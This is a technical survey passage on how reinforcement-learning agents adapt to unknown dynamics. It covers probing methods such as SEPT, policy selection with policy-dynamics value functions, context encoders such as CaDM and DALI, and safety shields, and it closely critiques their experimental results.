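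Even when the agent knows the family of environments, it may be unable to compute the best policy. Kwon and colleagues note that Steimle, Kaufman and Denton proved that exact planning is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Chen, Hu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that training has already found the best policy.

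Approximate planning is feasible when there are few environments. With two, the belief is a single number, and a program can plan over a fine grid of its possible values, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with M. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues proposed planning over every possible history until the agent has identified the environment, then using the best policy for that environment. They showed that no algorithm can be much faster for general strongly separated families, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. However, a bound for all families can greatly overstate the computation needed for one with a simple structure. For the corridor with unreliable keys and an accuracy of 1%, there are about 10⁸⁹ histories, but the agent described earlier only had to count its observations.

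### What the worst cases imply for physical systems

The hard families have features that many physical systems lack. In the combination lock, an almost correct sequence earns nothing, and in the room with the doors, a single choice determines the outcome. When friction or mass varies smoothly, similar actions usually work well in neighbouring environments, so an agent that confuses two such environments loses little.

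A simple example shows how little. Suppose an agent tries to stay at position 0 in a constant but unknown wind w, and each step adds random noise with variance σ²:

x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + w + noise

The penalty at each step is the square of the agent's distance from 0. An agent that knows the wind w cancels it exactly and incurs an average penalty of σ² per step. An agent that doesn't know w can measure it, with noise, by subtracting its own action and position from the next position. After t steps, the average of these measurements has an error variance of σ²/t, which is added to the expected penalty at the next step. Over 1,000 steps, the extra penalties add up to σ²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/999), or about 7.5σ², plus w² for the first step, when the agent has no measurements. The informed agent's total penalty over the same 1,000 steps is 1,000σ² on average.

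There are infinitely many possible winds, and the agent never identifies the true one exactly. It still loses very little, because the loss from a wrong estimate shrinks with the square of the error. Counting environments would be misleading here. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticises the bound of Chen, Hu and colleagues for growing as M³ log M, where M is the number of candidate simulators. If a designer chose ten values for each of three parameters, M would be 1,000 and M³ would be a billion, although most of the candidates would be almost interchangeable. Chen, Hu and colleagues also have a result for infinite families, which replaces M with other measures of complexity and requires smoothness near the true environment.

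Robots also have continuous states and actions, to which the bounds for finite families don't directly apply. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, all existing bounds for domain randomization assume at least a finite set of actions. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) studies a related training method, in which an adversary chooses difficult environments. It proves that for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the learned policy can compete with the best policy for the real system.

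Fujinami and colleagues studied linear systems too, but limited the controller to a fixed linear function of the last few states, since finding the best unrestricted history-dependent policy is generally intractable. They proved that gradient descent finds the best such controller for a sample of systems if the systems are similar enough and the initial controller already stabilises all of them. They say their similarity condition may be stricter than necessary.

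Smoothness doesn't remove the need for memory, however. If a in their example can take any value from −1.1 to 1.1, the family is smooth, but no memoryless linear controller stabilises all of it. The controller with one step of memory does, because it works for every a between −1.21 and 1.21. Mistakes can also be serious in a smooth family. A slight loss of grip can make a walking robot fall, and if it cannot get up again, it faces the same problem as the agent behind the wrong door.

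## How can a short probe reveal the dynamics?

In the corridor with reversible keys, an agent that knows the family of environments also knows that pressing a key will reveal the hidden bit. Usually the agent has to learn both how the dynamics vary and which first actions reveal the dynamics it faces. Early methods learned a model of the dynamics and used it to compute a new policy at test time. Single Episode Policy Transfer (SEPT), by Yang and colleagues, trains the policy in advance and uses the first few steps of the episode to estimate the context.

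### Planning with a learned model

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris model the dynamics as a weighted combination of functions, with the weights as the hidden context. Each function is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between observed points and estimates its own uncertainty. Once the agent has learned these functions, it only has to estimate the weights in a new environment. In Acrobot, the agent updated the weights during each real episode but changed its policy only afterwards, by practising in five simulated episodes. It was close to optimal by the second real episode. An agent that started from one average model of all environments took 15 episodes to reach the level that this agent reached in five.

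Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. Killian and colleagues replaced them with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Its inputs are the state, the action and a latent vector for the context, so the effect of the context can depend on the state. In their navigation problem, training over 300 episodes took about 8 hours, compared with nearly 70 for Gaussian processes. In a new environment, the agent completes an exploratory episode, fits the latent vector and the network to it, and then trains a policy from scratch in simulated episodes. The agent performed well in navigation, Acrobot and HIV treatment, but only after that first episode.

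Yang and colleagues tested this method within one episode by letting it update its model and policy every 10 steps. A test episode then took about 43 minutes in navigation, 47 in Acrobot and 23 in HIV treatment, because the agent had to practise in many simulated episodes during the real one. Meanwhile, it had to act with a partly trained policy. SEPT took 0.04 to 0.6 seconds per episode.

In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020), the agent infers the latent variables and uses model predictive control instead of training a policy. At every step, it searches for a good sequence of actions in the learned model and carries out only the first one.

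SEPT explores to identify the latent vector quickly and learns a policy that takes this vector as an input, as Killian and colleagues had suggested.

### How SEPT works

A test episode has three stages:

1. A probe policy acts for a fixed number of steps: 2 in navigation, 5 in Acrobot and 8 in HIV treatment.
2. An encoder converts the resulting trajectory τ into a latent vector ẑ, which has 2, 2 and 6 components in the three problems.
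3. A control policy π(a|s,ẑ) acts for the rest of the episode, with ẑ held constant.

The agent does not change its weights or use rewards during the test. It could therefore treat a patient even if the reward depended on quantities measurable only in a simulator.

The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE). It produces a normal distribution q(z|τ) over latent vectors, and a decoder p(τ|z) tries to reconstruct the trajectory from a sample. Training maximises

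L(τ) = E_q[log p(τ|z)] − β · KL(q(z|τ) ‖ N(0,I))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to keep the encodings close to a standard normal distribution. Yang and colleagues set β to 1.

They also subtract the entropy of q to make the encodings more precise. At full weight, this cancels the part of the second term that rewards spread in q, so the objective favours a single best estimate. The control policy receives only this estimate, not a belief, so it has no direct way to tell whether the probe was inconclusive and caution is needed.

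The encoder reads the trajectory in order because Yang and colleagues argue that some differences between environments appear only over several steps. By Bayes' rule, the order of complete transitions (s,a,s') carries no information about the context, since their probabilities are multiplied together. But SEPT stores a trajectory as a list of states and actions, so the encoder needs the order to know which state followed which action. The list ends with an action but not the resulting state, so a two-step probe in navigation provides only one complete transition.

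During training, the probe runs at the start of each episode and adds its trajectory to a store of the latest 1,000 probe trajectories. The VAE trains on samples from this store, and its objective L(τ) also serves as the probe's reward. The encoder then produces ẑ, and the control policy finishes the episode and learns from the task reward. After 5 to 10 episodes, training moves to another environment. The method requires a signal when the environment changes, but it doesn't require the true context.

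Because all the parts train together, the control policy learns to act on the encodings it will receive, including inaccurate ones. Some earlier methods trained a separate policy for each environment and then trained a single policy to imitate them all, which requires a lot of training when there are many environments. At test time, SEPT does not need the decoder, the stored trajectories or either reward.

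### Does the reward favour informative probes?

The objective L(τ) is a lower bound on log p(τ), the log-probability of the trajectory across all training environments. The average of log p(τ) is −H(τ), where the entropy H(τ) measures how unpredictable the trajectories are. A probe that maximises this reward therefore makes its trajectories as predictable as possible. However, the information that a trajectory provides about the context d is

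I(d;τ) = H(τ) − H(τ|d)

where H(τ|d) is the unpredictability that remains when the context is known. Since H(τ) = I(d;τ) + H(τ|d), minimising H(τ) discourages both random noise and differences between environments. Reducing noise helps the encoder, but the differences are what the probe is supposed to find.

Suppose the corridor had a third key, C, that did nothing. The table gives the entropies in nats for a probe of one key press, including the choice of key and the resulting move.

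| Probe | H(τ) | H(τ\|d) | I(d;τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press A | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Choose A or B by coin toss | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

SEPT's reward ranks the useless key first. Reversing the reward would rank the coin toss first, although it reveals no more than pressing A.

Yang and colleagues reply that any randomness in the environment prevents the probe from learning to stand still. They argue that trajectories from different environments will still differ, so the VAE will model them poorly and the reward will be low. But noise that affects every probe equally does not change how the probes rank. If a light in the corridor flickered at random, it would add the same entropy to all three rows, and pressing C would still earn the highest reward. Their argument holds if standing still produces more noise than acting. Standing still is also harmless if it reveals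 the context anyway, for example when a boat's drift reveals the current.

The experiments compared SEPT with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Navigation | Acrobot | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe: encode the control policy's own first steps | worse than SEPT | similar | worse |
| Reward the probe for changing the state as much as possible | worse | slightly better | worse |
| Reverse the sign of SEPT's reward | worse | no clear difference | worse |

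A dedicated probe therefore helped in two of the three problems, and in those two, rewarding predictable trajectories worked better than rewarding varied ones. But the navigation result is weak evidence that rewarding predictability leads the probe to informative actions. The hidden bit in that problem reverses every action, so almost any probe reveals it unless a wall blocks the movement. Rewarding varied trajectories may have worked less well because they are harder for the VAE to model. Yang and colleagues did not report results for a random probe or for one rewarded directly for information.

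### Navigation, Acrobot and HIV treatment

Yang and colleagues trained each method 20 times and tested every trained agent in 10 navigation environments, 5 Acrobot environments and 5 simulated patients. The table gives the average number of steps to solve the navigation and Acrobot problems. Unsolved episodes count as 50 steps in navigation and 200 in Acrobot.

| Method | Navigation | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
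| One memoryless policy trained on all environments | 49 | 114 |
| Memoryless policy trained on the worst 10% of episodes | 49 | 91 |
| MAML, with one gradient step | 49 | 99 |
| Bayesian neural network | 34 | 169 |
| SEPT | 20 | 100 |
| Policy given the true context | 12 | 88 |

SEPT's clearest success was in navigation, where the memoryless policies almost never reached the goal. It still averaged 8 more steps than the policy given the true context. The probe's length can explain only part of that gap, because an agent that had to undo both probing steps would need only about 16 steps in total. A failed episode counts as 50 steps, so failing about one episode in eight would account for the rest.

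In Acrobot, whose test environments lie between and slightly beyond the training ones, the memoryless policy that trained on its worst episodes came within 3 steps of the policy with the true context, so there was little to gain from adaptation. SEPT solved the problem faster than the ordinary memoryless policy, but its average return was no better (−23.1 against −22.2, with standard errors of 2 to 3).

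In HIV treatment, SEPT scored significantly higher than every other method, while the policy with the true context did no better than the memoryless policy. The policy with the true context may have had too few examples, since the training set contained only five patients. SEPT trained on the same five, but its encoder summarised how each patient responded, and that summary may have been easier to use than the true context. Low headroom, as defined by Smirnov and colleagues, does not explain the result well, because SEPT did benefit from an estimate.

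These results date from 2019 and involve small problems with discrete actions. SEPT was robust to changes in probe length and latent vector size, and took about twice as long to train as an ordinary policy.

### Rewarding information directly

Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019) had already used a reward closer to mutual information in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*. They train two models to predict the next state and give one of them an embedding of a 10-step probe. The probe's reward is how much the embedding reduces the prediction error. Pressing a useless key would earn no reward, because it would not improve any prediction. Zhou and colleagues also place different environments in the same state and apply the same action, so that the models can't infer the context from the current state.

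The method was tested on Hopper, a one-legged robot with eight varying parameters, and on Striker, where a robot arm hits an object towards a target.

| Policy | Hopper: return | Striker: distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, domain randomization | 1,025 | 0.30 m |
| Last 10 steps as input | 1,143 | 0.26 m |
| 10 random steps as input | 1,101 | 0.41 m |
| Learned probe | 1,303 | 0.16 m |
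| True context as input | 1,474 | 0.13 m |

However, the environment was reset after the learned probe, so probing had no consequences for the task. When the control policy had to continue from where the probe stopped, its return in Hopper fell to 1,193 ± 304, and in Striker it performed about as well as the memoryless policy. Most of its advantage over a policy that remembers its last 10 steps therefore depended on the reset.

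Information about the dynamics is also useful only if the agent can tell the parameters apart and needs them for the task. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure information with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the probability of a trajectory responds to small changes in the parameters. Many combinations of parameters have almost no effect on this probability, and some parameters, like the mass and motor strength of a cart on a frictionless track, cannot be told apart. The method directs exploration towards the parameters that the data can reveal and reduces the influence of the others on the reward. In navigation and manipulation tasks, these two steps improved performance by 35% and 22%.

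In *Poke and Strike*, Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025) decide how accurately to estimate each parameter by measuring its effect on the task. Their robot must strike a puck into a goal beyond its reach, so it gets only one attempt. They first train a policy that is given the puck's true properties, such as friction and centre of mass. They then give this policy wrong values, one property at a time, and record how quickly its success rate falls. The probing policy earns a reward when its estimates are accurate enough for the task, and it stops when the estimated uncertainty is low enough.

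This approach succeeded in 90.1% of simulated attempts, with less than 1.2 seconds of probing on average. No baseline exceeded 40%, including policies with memory, which had to learn how to probe from a reward that came only after the strike. Success fell to 47.3% when every property had the loosest tolerance, and with the strictest tolerance, the probe reached the required accuracy in only 8% of attempts. A real robot succeeded in 8 of 9 attempts with three different pucks. The method needs a simulator that supplies the true properties, and it cannot correct for errors in the simulator's equations.

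### Differences that a short probe misses

SEPT can fail if the environments behave identically during the probe. For example, if a robot reaches a patch of ice only after the probe, ẑ is not updated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the difficulty of handling dynamics that change during an episode. They tried a variant, DynaSEPT, in which one policy keeps updating ẑ and shifts between probing and acting according to its uncertainty. It did worse than SEPT when the dynamics were constant, but better in a navigation problem where the dynamics switched after 10 steps.

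An agent cannot identify the dynamics by observing for longer if its actions are uninformative. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) considers a robot with a weakened joint that its current task does not use. The robot's observations are identical to a healthy robot's, however long it operates. The method therefore tests individual joints before the robot learns its next task, choosing tests by how much they should reduce the expected loss relative to their cost. It then estimates the joint's remaining strength and computes a lower bound on the return for each possible task. If the bound is too low, the robot uses a safe fallback policy. The bound relies on a calibrated model of the faults, and the method assumes that at most one joint has changed.

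### Safety while the context is unknown

A probe can also do damage. Braking hard tests a car's grip but is dangerous in traffic, and SEPT's reward does not account for such risks. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, note that fast-adaptation methods, including SEPT, generally ignore safety while the agent adapts.

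One method predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions and fits the weights to the transitions observed so far. The policy receives these weights as its estimate of the context. Near a hazard, a shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and keeps those that leave enough safety margin. The required margin grows when recent predictions have been inaccurate. If no action passes, the shield picks the one with the best safety score.

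Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues trained simulated robots with gravity, mass, friction and other parameters scaled by factors of 0.3 to 1.7, then tested them with factors of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5. The shield, combined with a training objective that discourages unsafe actions, balanced return and safety violations better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The shield increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%.

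They also proved that the long-run rate of violations is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε̄ allows for steps when no safe action is available. With δ = 0.02, the bound is 2% if a safe action always exists, but about 12% if ε̄ is 0.1. Because the bound applies to an average over an unlimited number of steps, it guarantees nothing about the first five or ten, when the agent has few transitions for estimating the context or its own prediction error.

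## How can an agent choose a policy for a new environment without trying it?

SEPT gives a single control policy an estimate of the context. An agent can instead store many policies and use the first few steps of an episode to choose one. In the corridor with reversible keys, it would need only two policies, one that always presses A and one that always presses B, and it could choose between them after a single key press. When the dynamics vary in more complicated ways, the agent has to predict how well each policy would do in an environment where none of them has run.

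Raileanu and colleagues trained a function to make this prediction and called it a policy-dynamics value function (PD-VF). An ordinary value function predicts the return of one policy in one environment. A PD-VF also takes the policy π and the context d as inputs:

W(s,π,d) = E[G | start in s, follow π, next states drawn from T_d]

Raileanu and colleagues argue that finding the best policy in a large collection may be easier than training one policy to cope with a wide range of dynamics.

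Other researchers also made the policy an input to the value function in 2020, so that one function could evaluate many policies. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber used the policy's parameters as the input in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* used a learned policy embedding, to give each new policy in a training run better initial value estimates. Unlike these methods, PD-VF also takes the dynamics as an input.

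### Embedding environments and policies

Raileanu and colleagues first trained five policies in each of 15 training environments, for 3 million steps each, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then ran all 75 policies in all 15 environments, so the data show how each policy behaves under dynamics it did not train on. Their description of the method also includes checkpoints, which are copies of each policy from earlier in its training.

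Two encoders turn these data into vectors. The dynamics encoder E_d reads transitions from the first few steps of an episode, and a decoder uses the result to predict next states. The policy encoder E_π reads state–action pairs from a whole episode, and a second decoder uses the result to predict actions:

z_d = E_d({(s,a,s')}),  ŝ' = D_d(s,a,z_d)

z_π = E_π({(s,a)}),  â = D_π(s,z_π)

Training minimises the squared prediction errors. The policy decoder D_π is itself a policy, because it outputs an action for any state and policy embedding.

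With this design, storing information in the wrong embedding does little to improve predictions. The dynamics decoder already receives the action, so information about which policy chose it would not help. The policy decoder already receives the state, and a memoryless policy's action doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state, so information about the dynamics would not help either. Both encoders are transformers without positional encoding, so they treat their input as an unordered set. The policy encoder therefore receives the actions the agent took but no information about which state followed each one.

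The separation is not guaranteed, because the states a policy visits still depend on the dynamics. In plots from most experiments, the dynamics embeddings were grouped by environment and the policy embeddings by policy. In Ant-wind, where a four-legged robot walks in wind, the dynamics embeddings also contained information about the policy.

In the plots, the embeddings of held-out environments also lay on the same smooth curve as those of the training environments. In the Swimmer task, this is partly because Raileanu and colleagues scale every embedding to unit length and the dynamics embedding has only two components, so it must lie on a circle. The encoder still had to learn the order of the environments around the circle.

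### Finding the best policy with a matrix

The value function is quadratic in the policy embedding:

W(s₀,z_π,z_d) = z_πᵀ A(s₀,z_d) z_π,  with A = LLᵀ

A neural network receives the initial state s₀ and the dynamics embedding z_d and outputs a triangular matrix L. The policy embedding has 8 components, so A is an 8 × 8 symmetric matrix with 36 free entries. The network trains on observed returns.

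Multiplying L by its transpose ensures that A has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 with perpendicular unit eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on. The value can then be written as

W = λ₁(u₁ᵀz)² + λ₂(u₂ᵀz)² + …

For a unit vector z, the squared terms add up to 1, so W is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight is on λ₁, that is, when z = u₁. For a matrix of this kind, u₁ is also the top singular vector, which a standard routine can compute immediately.

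Suppose policy embeddings had two components and

A = [[2,1],[1,2]]

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The embedding z = (1,1)/√2 has a predicted return of 3, compared with 2 for (1,0) and 1 for (1,−1)/√2. The agent therefore decodes (1,1)/√2 into a policy, even if no stored policy has exactly that embedding.

However, z and −z always have the same predicted return, although they may decode to very different policies. If the encoder placed "always press A" at z and "always press B" at −z, no matrix could rank one above the other. In the published code, *pdvf_networks.py* computes a linear term that could distinguish the two embeddings but leaves it out of the value. The paper gives no rule for choosing the sign, and the sign that a singular-vector routine returns does not depend on which policy is better. A simple remedy would be to use whichever of z and −z is closer to the embedding of a stored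 policy.

The quadratic form also restricts what the agent can represent. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, and these are the two best policies. Unless their embeddings are exact opposites, every unit-length combination of them must have the same top score, including one that might send the robot straight into the obstacle. Raileanu and colleagues suggest a more general neural network as future work, but the agent would then have to search for the best policy instead of computing it directly.

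W also cannot be negative, although returns in Ant-wind go as low as −336. The functions in *env_utils.py* can rescale returns using a fixed minimum and maximum. They multiply the running total by γ before adding each new reward, which discounts early rewards instead of late ones unless γ is 1. With γ = 0.99, the first reward in a 256-step episode would count for only 8% as much as the last.

### Why the agent tests its own choices during training

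Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return favours policies whose return the model overestimates. If 75 policies were equally good and each prediction had an independent, normally distributed error, the highest prediction would be too high by about 2.4 standard deviations on average. The overestimate can be larger when the agent searches a continuous space of embeddings, because it can choose embeddings unlike any in the training data.

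Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, observed this in a related method. When they searched for a policy embedding by following the gradient of the predicted return, the search reached regions where predicted returns no longer matched actual returns and the decoder no longer produced coherent behaviour.

Raileanu and colleagues collect a separate round of data to address each problem. To improve the value function, they find the embedding it scores highest for each training environment, run the decoded policy there and add the actual return to the training data. If the value function overestimated that return, retraining lowers the estimate.

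To improve the policy decoder, they add the states that these chosen policies visit to its training data. A decoder trained only on the stored policies' states may make a small mistake, reach an unfamiliar state and then make larger mistakes. The paper's charts label this step "Dagger", the name of an imitation-learning method in which an expert provides the right actions for newly visited states. The paper doesn't specify which actions the decoder learns to predict in the added states.

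After 200 initial passes through the data, Raileanu and colleagues repeat the cycle up to 20 times, with 100 passes each time. They keep the model with the lowest prediction error on separate trajectories from the training environments.

### Four tasks and five comparisons

They tested the method in four simulated tasks. Spaceship, Swimmer and Ant-wind use the circular split described earlier, which varies the charges, the current and the wind respectively. Ant-legs uses the leg-length split. In Spaceship, the ship has to leave a room through a door. The agent receives a reward only at the end of the episode, and the reward falls exponentially with the ship's distance from the door.

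At the start of each test episode, one of the stored policies acts for 1 step in Spaceship and Swimmer, 2 in Ant-wind and 4 in Ant-legs. The agent then estimates z_d, computes the best policy embedding and follows the decoded policy for the rest of the episode. Unlike SEPT's probe, the stored policy was not trained to produce informative transitions, but one transition can still be enough in a simulator without noise.

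The comparisons were:

- **Specialists:** PPO policies trained directly in each test environment, as an upper bound.
- **One policy for all:** a memoryless PPO policy trained on all the training environments.
- **Conditioned policy:** a PPO policy that receives the dynamics embedding as an input.
- **MAML:** the gradient-based method described earlier, which looks for initial weights θ that maximise the average of J_d(θ + α∇J_d(θ)), where J_d is the expected return in environment d and α is the step size. Here it takes one step in each test environment.
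- **RL²:** a recurrent policy that also receives the previous action and reward. It adapts by changing its memory, while its weights stay fixed.

Raileanu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. The number of test episodes per environment was 100 according to the main text, but 10 according to an appendix. Excluding the specialists, PD-VF had the highest average return in most test environments, and it roughly matched the specialists in Spaceship and Swimmer. In the training environments, it did about as well as the other methods. The paper shows PD-VF's returns only in bar charts, so the size of its advantage is hard to state precisely.

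The short adaptation period put the meta-learning methods at a disadvantage. In Spaceship, MAML had to learn from a single transition, normally with a reward of zero, which gave its gradient step almost no information. Raileanu and colleagues say that RL² also adapted from only a short trajectory, but a recurrent policy can normally keep updating its memory until the episode ends. The results show that these methods do poorly with one to four steps of evidence, but not how they would compare over a whole episode.

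The conditioned policy approximates SEPT, because Yang and colleagues' code was not available. It has a similar universal policy but no trained probe, and its encoder learns by predicting next states instead of reconstructing trajectories. The conditioned policy's lower returns suggest that choosing among policies can be better than conditioning one policy on the same dynamics embedding, but they don't establish that PD-VF outperforms SEPT itself.

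### How much could a good choice gain?

The appendix gives the returns of 20 PPO policies, each trained in a different environment and run in all 20. We can use these to calculate the returns that simple selection rules would get without a PD-VF. The table shows averages over the five test environments.

| Rule for choosing a PPO policy | Swimmer | Spaceship | Ant-wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist trained in the test environment | 149 | 0.68 | 535 |
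| The policy from the nearest training environment | 136 | 0.40 | 598 |
| The policy with the best average in training environments | 174 | 0.85 | 551 |
| The best training policy for each test environment, chosen in hindsight | 174 | 0.92 | 679 |

"Nearest" means nearest in true angle. The middle test environment is equally far from two training environments, so the table reports whichever of their policies did better.

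A single policy chosen for its average return in training would have beaten the specialists in all three tasks, although it would never adapt. Some specialists had trained badly, such as the Spaceship specialist for environment 16, which earned zero everywhere. The bar charts average over five seeds, so the specialists' scores there may differ from those in the table.

Swimmer hardly requires adaptation, because the policy trained in environment 8 earned more than the other 19 in every test environment. In Spaceship, the policy with the best training average earned between 0.79 and 0.99 in all 20 environments. PD-VF came close to the specialists only in these two tasks, so its results there are weak evidence of successful adaptation. Raileanu and colleagues did not report a comparison with the best fixed policy from training.

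The choice of policy matters more in Ant-wind. In environment 16, the policy from environment 15 earned 654 and the policy from environment 5 earned 248. In environment 19, the same two policies earned 393 and 813. Choosing the best policy for each environment would have earned 23% more than the best fixed policy from training. Part of this gain is due to chance, because picking the highest of 15 measured returns favours those that noise has raised.

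### Does it help to model poor policies?

Raileanu and colleagues claim that PD-VF benefits from learning from both good and poor policies, because a policy that fails in one environment may be the best in another. The training data must include some poor results. If the model were trained on only the best policy for each environment, it could predict every return from the dynamics embedding alone, and the data wouldn't show what happens when the agent chooses the wrong policy.

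PD-VF did better overall than four simpler versions of the method. The nearest-neighbour version finds the training environment whose dynamics embedding is closest to the new environment's and uses the policy trained there. The clustering version groups similar environments, trains a new policy for each group and uses the one for the closest group. The other two versions each omit one of the two rounds of data collection.

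The first two comparisons suggest that predicting returns is more useful than knowing which environments are similar. But the nearest neighbour's policy can be bad for reasons unrelated to the dynamics. In the Spaceship figures, the policy from environment 1 earned zero everywhere, yet it is the nearest neighbour's policy for two of the five test environments. A model that predicts returns can learn to avoid such a policy, but so could an agent that only compared average training returns.

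The versions without further data collection test whether the model is accurate for the policies it chooses. None of the four separates the effect of poor policies from that of the value function as a whole. Raileanu and colleagues could have separated them by keeping the same value function and removing the unfinished checkpoints, or the worst policies, from its training data. It is also unclear how many checkpoints the reported experiments used, because the appendix counts only 75 policies, five for each training environment.

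### The cost of training and of choosing only once

Training the 75 policies takes 225 million steps per task. For each of the 1,125 pairs of policy and environment, the encoders need another 200 trajectories and the value function needs 40 more, for a total of 270,000 trajectories before the agent starts testing its own choices. But adapting at test time takes only a few network evaluations and the decomposition of an 8 × 8 matrix, and it requires no rewards from the test environment.

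The agent chooses a policy once and cannot revise it. This matters less in a simulator without noise than it would in the corridor with unreliable keys, where each key works as intended 70% of the time. Suppose the agent pressed one key once and from then on always pressed whichever key seemed more likely to move it right. It would choose the wrong key in 30% of episodes and then need more than 20,000 steps on average to reach a goal five cells from the start. The agent that keeps updating its estimate needs 18 steps on average. A longer probe would make a wrong choice less likely, but the agent still could not correct one.

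### Later work on searching for policies

The PD-VF results have no well-known independent replication, but later methods use similar components. Bobrin and colleagues, for example, also encode transitions as an unordered set, but they calculate a policy's label from the reward function instead of predicting each policy's return. They did not compare their method with PD-VF.

Li and colleagues also search a space of policies, but in an environment with fixed dynamics. They train policy embeddings so that policies with similar returns are close together. They allow only search steps along the main directions in which nearby training embeddings vary, which keeps the search where the predictions are reliable.

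Li and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to reach a target return for forward movement while limiting its energy use. In 98 of 100 tasks, the search found an embedding whose predicted values met the requirements. When they ran the decoded policies, the forward return differed from the target by about 12% on average. Without the training objective that orders embeddings by return, the search succeeded in only 11 tasks and the average error was 41%. They leave varying dynamics for future work.

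## How do agents keep adapting while they act?

SEPT and PD-VF both fix their estimate of the context after a few steps, so an early mistake lasts for the whole episode. Most later methods have no separate probing phase. The agent works on its task from the start and keeps updating its estimate from recent transitions. Depending on the method, the training signal for the estimate can be the next state, the true parameters of a simulator, or only the reward.

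### Learning the context by predicting the next state

Zhou and colleagues had used next-state prediction to reward a probing policy. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train an encoder that runs at every step. In their method, CaDM, the encoder g turns the last K transitions into a dynamics embedding z_t. One network, f, uses z_t to predict the next state from the current state and action. Another, b, works backwards and predicts the current state from the next one. The three networks train together to minimise

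L = −(1/M) Σ_{i=t}^{t+M−1} [log f(s_{i+1}|s_i,a_i,z_t) + β log b(s_i|s_{i+1},a_i,z_t)]

where M is the number of future steps and β is the weight of the backward predictions. The encoder sees only past transitions, but the loss measures predictions about future ones. Remembering a stumble that will not recur doesn't lower the loss, whereas estimating a constant such as the robot's mass does. If f and b output normal distributions with a fixed variance, minimising L amounts to minimising the squared prediction error, which later methods use directly.

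The encoder takes changes in state as input instead of the states themselves. In the earlier wind problem, for example, subtracting the action from the change in state gives the wind, wherever the agent is.

At test time, CaDM uses its forward model for model predictive control, so it needs to know the reward function to compare plans. The table shows average returns with and without CaDM for two kinds of model, on the two-legged HalfCheetah with varying mass.

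| Model | Training range | Moderately outside | Far outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1,561 | 1,027 | 687 |
| Single network, past transitions as extra inputs | 1,301 | 761 | 662 |
| Single network with CaDM | 3,537 | 1,556 | 1,265 |
| Ensemble of networks | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| Ensemble with CaDM | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |

CaDM nearly doubled the ensemble's return even within the training range, so part of its benefit is unrelated to held-out environments. It also helped the ensemble keep its performance under unfamiliar dynamics. In the moderate test, the ensemble earned 86% of its training return with CaDM and 46% without it.

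Adding past transitions to the single network's inputs made the network perform worse, although CaDM's encoder uses the same kind of evidence. CaDM differs from that network in both architecture and loss. When Lee and colleagues varied only the loss, predicting several future steps in both directions worked best.

A policy trained with PPO also received the embedding. In Pendulum tests moderately outside the training range, this raised the average return from −1,113 to −280. In CartPole, PPO without memory already scored 199 out of 200 in the same kind of test, which left almost no room for improvement.

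### A context encoder inside a world model

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (NeurIPS 2025) presents DALI, which adds a similar encoder to DreamerV3. DreamerV3 learns a recurrent model of its environment, called a world model, and trains its policy on trajectories that this model generates. Its recurrent state already gives it memory, so it could infer the context without a separate encoder. However, that state has a fixed size and must also track the robot's motion, which may crowd out information about the context.

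DALI's encoder is a transformer that reads the last K observations and actions and trains on the squared error

‖o_{t+1} − f(o_t,a_t,z_t)‖²

where o is the agent's observation. In the published results, z_t enters the world model only where it encodes the current observation. A deeper version also passes z_t directly to the recurrent state, the policy and the value function.

The tests used two tasks. In Ball-in-Cup, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup while gravity and string length vary. In Walker, gravity and motor strength vary. Training covered gravity from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and the extrapolation tests went down to 0.1 and up to 2 times normal. Within the training range, all methods scored between 0.92 and 0.97. The table gives their scores outside that range.

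| Agent | Ball-in-Cup, from state | Ball-in-Cup, from images | Walker, from state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with domain randomization | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| True context, added to the observation | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| True context, added throughout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| DALI, better version | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

DALI's largest relative gain over DreamerV3 was 96%, but this was from 0.14 to 0.27, so the agent still did badly. The comparison also slightly favours DALI, because its better version differs between tasks. An extra loss that ties z_t to the world model's state helped in Ball-in-Cup and usually hurt in Walker. In Walker from images, an agent given the true context scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for DALI.

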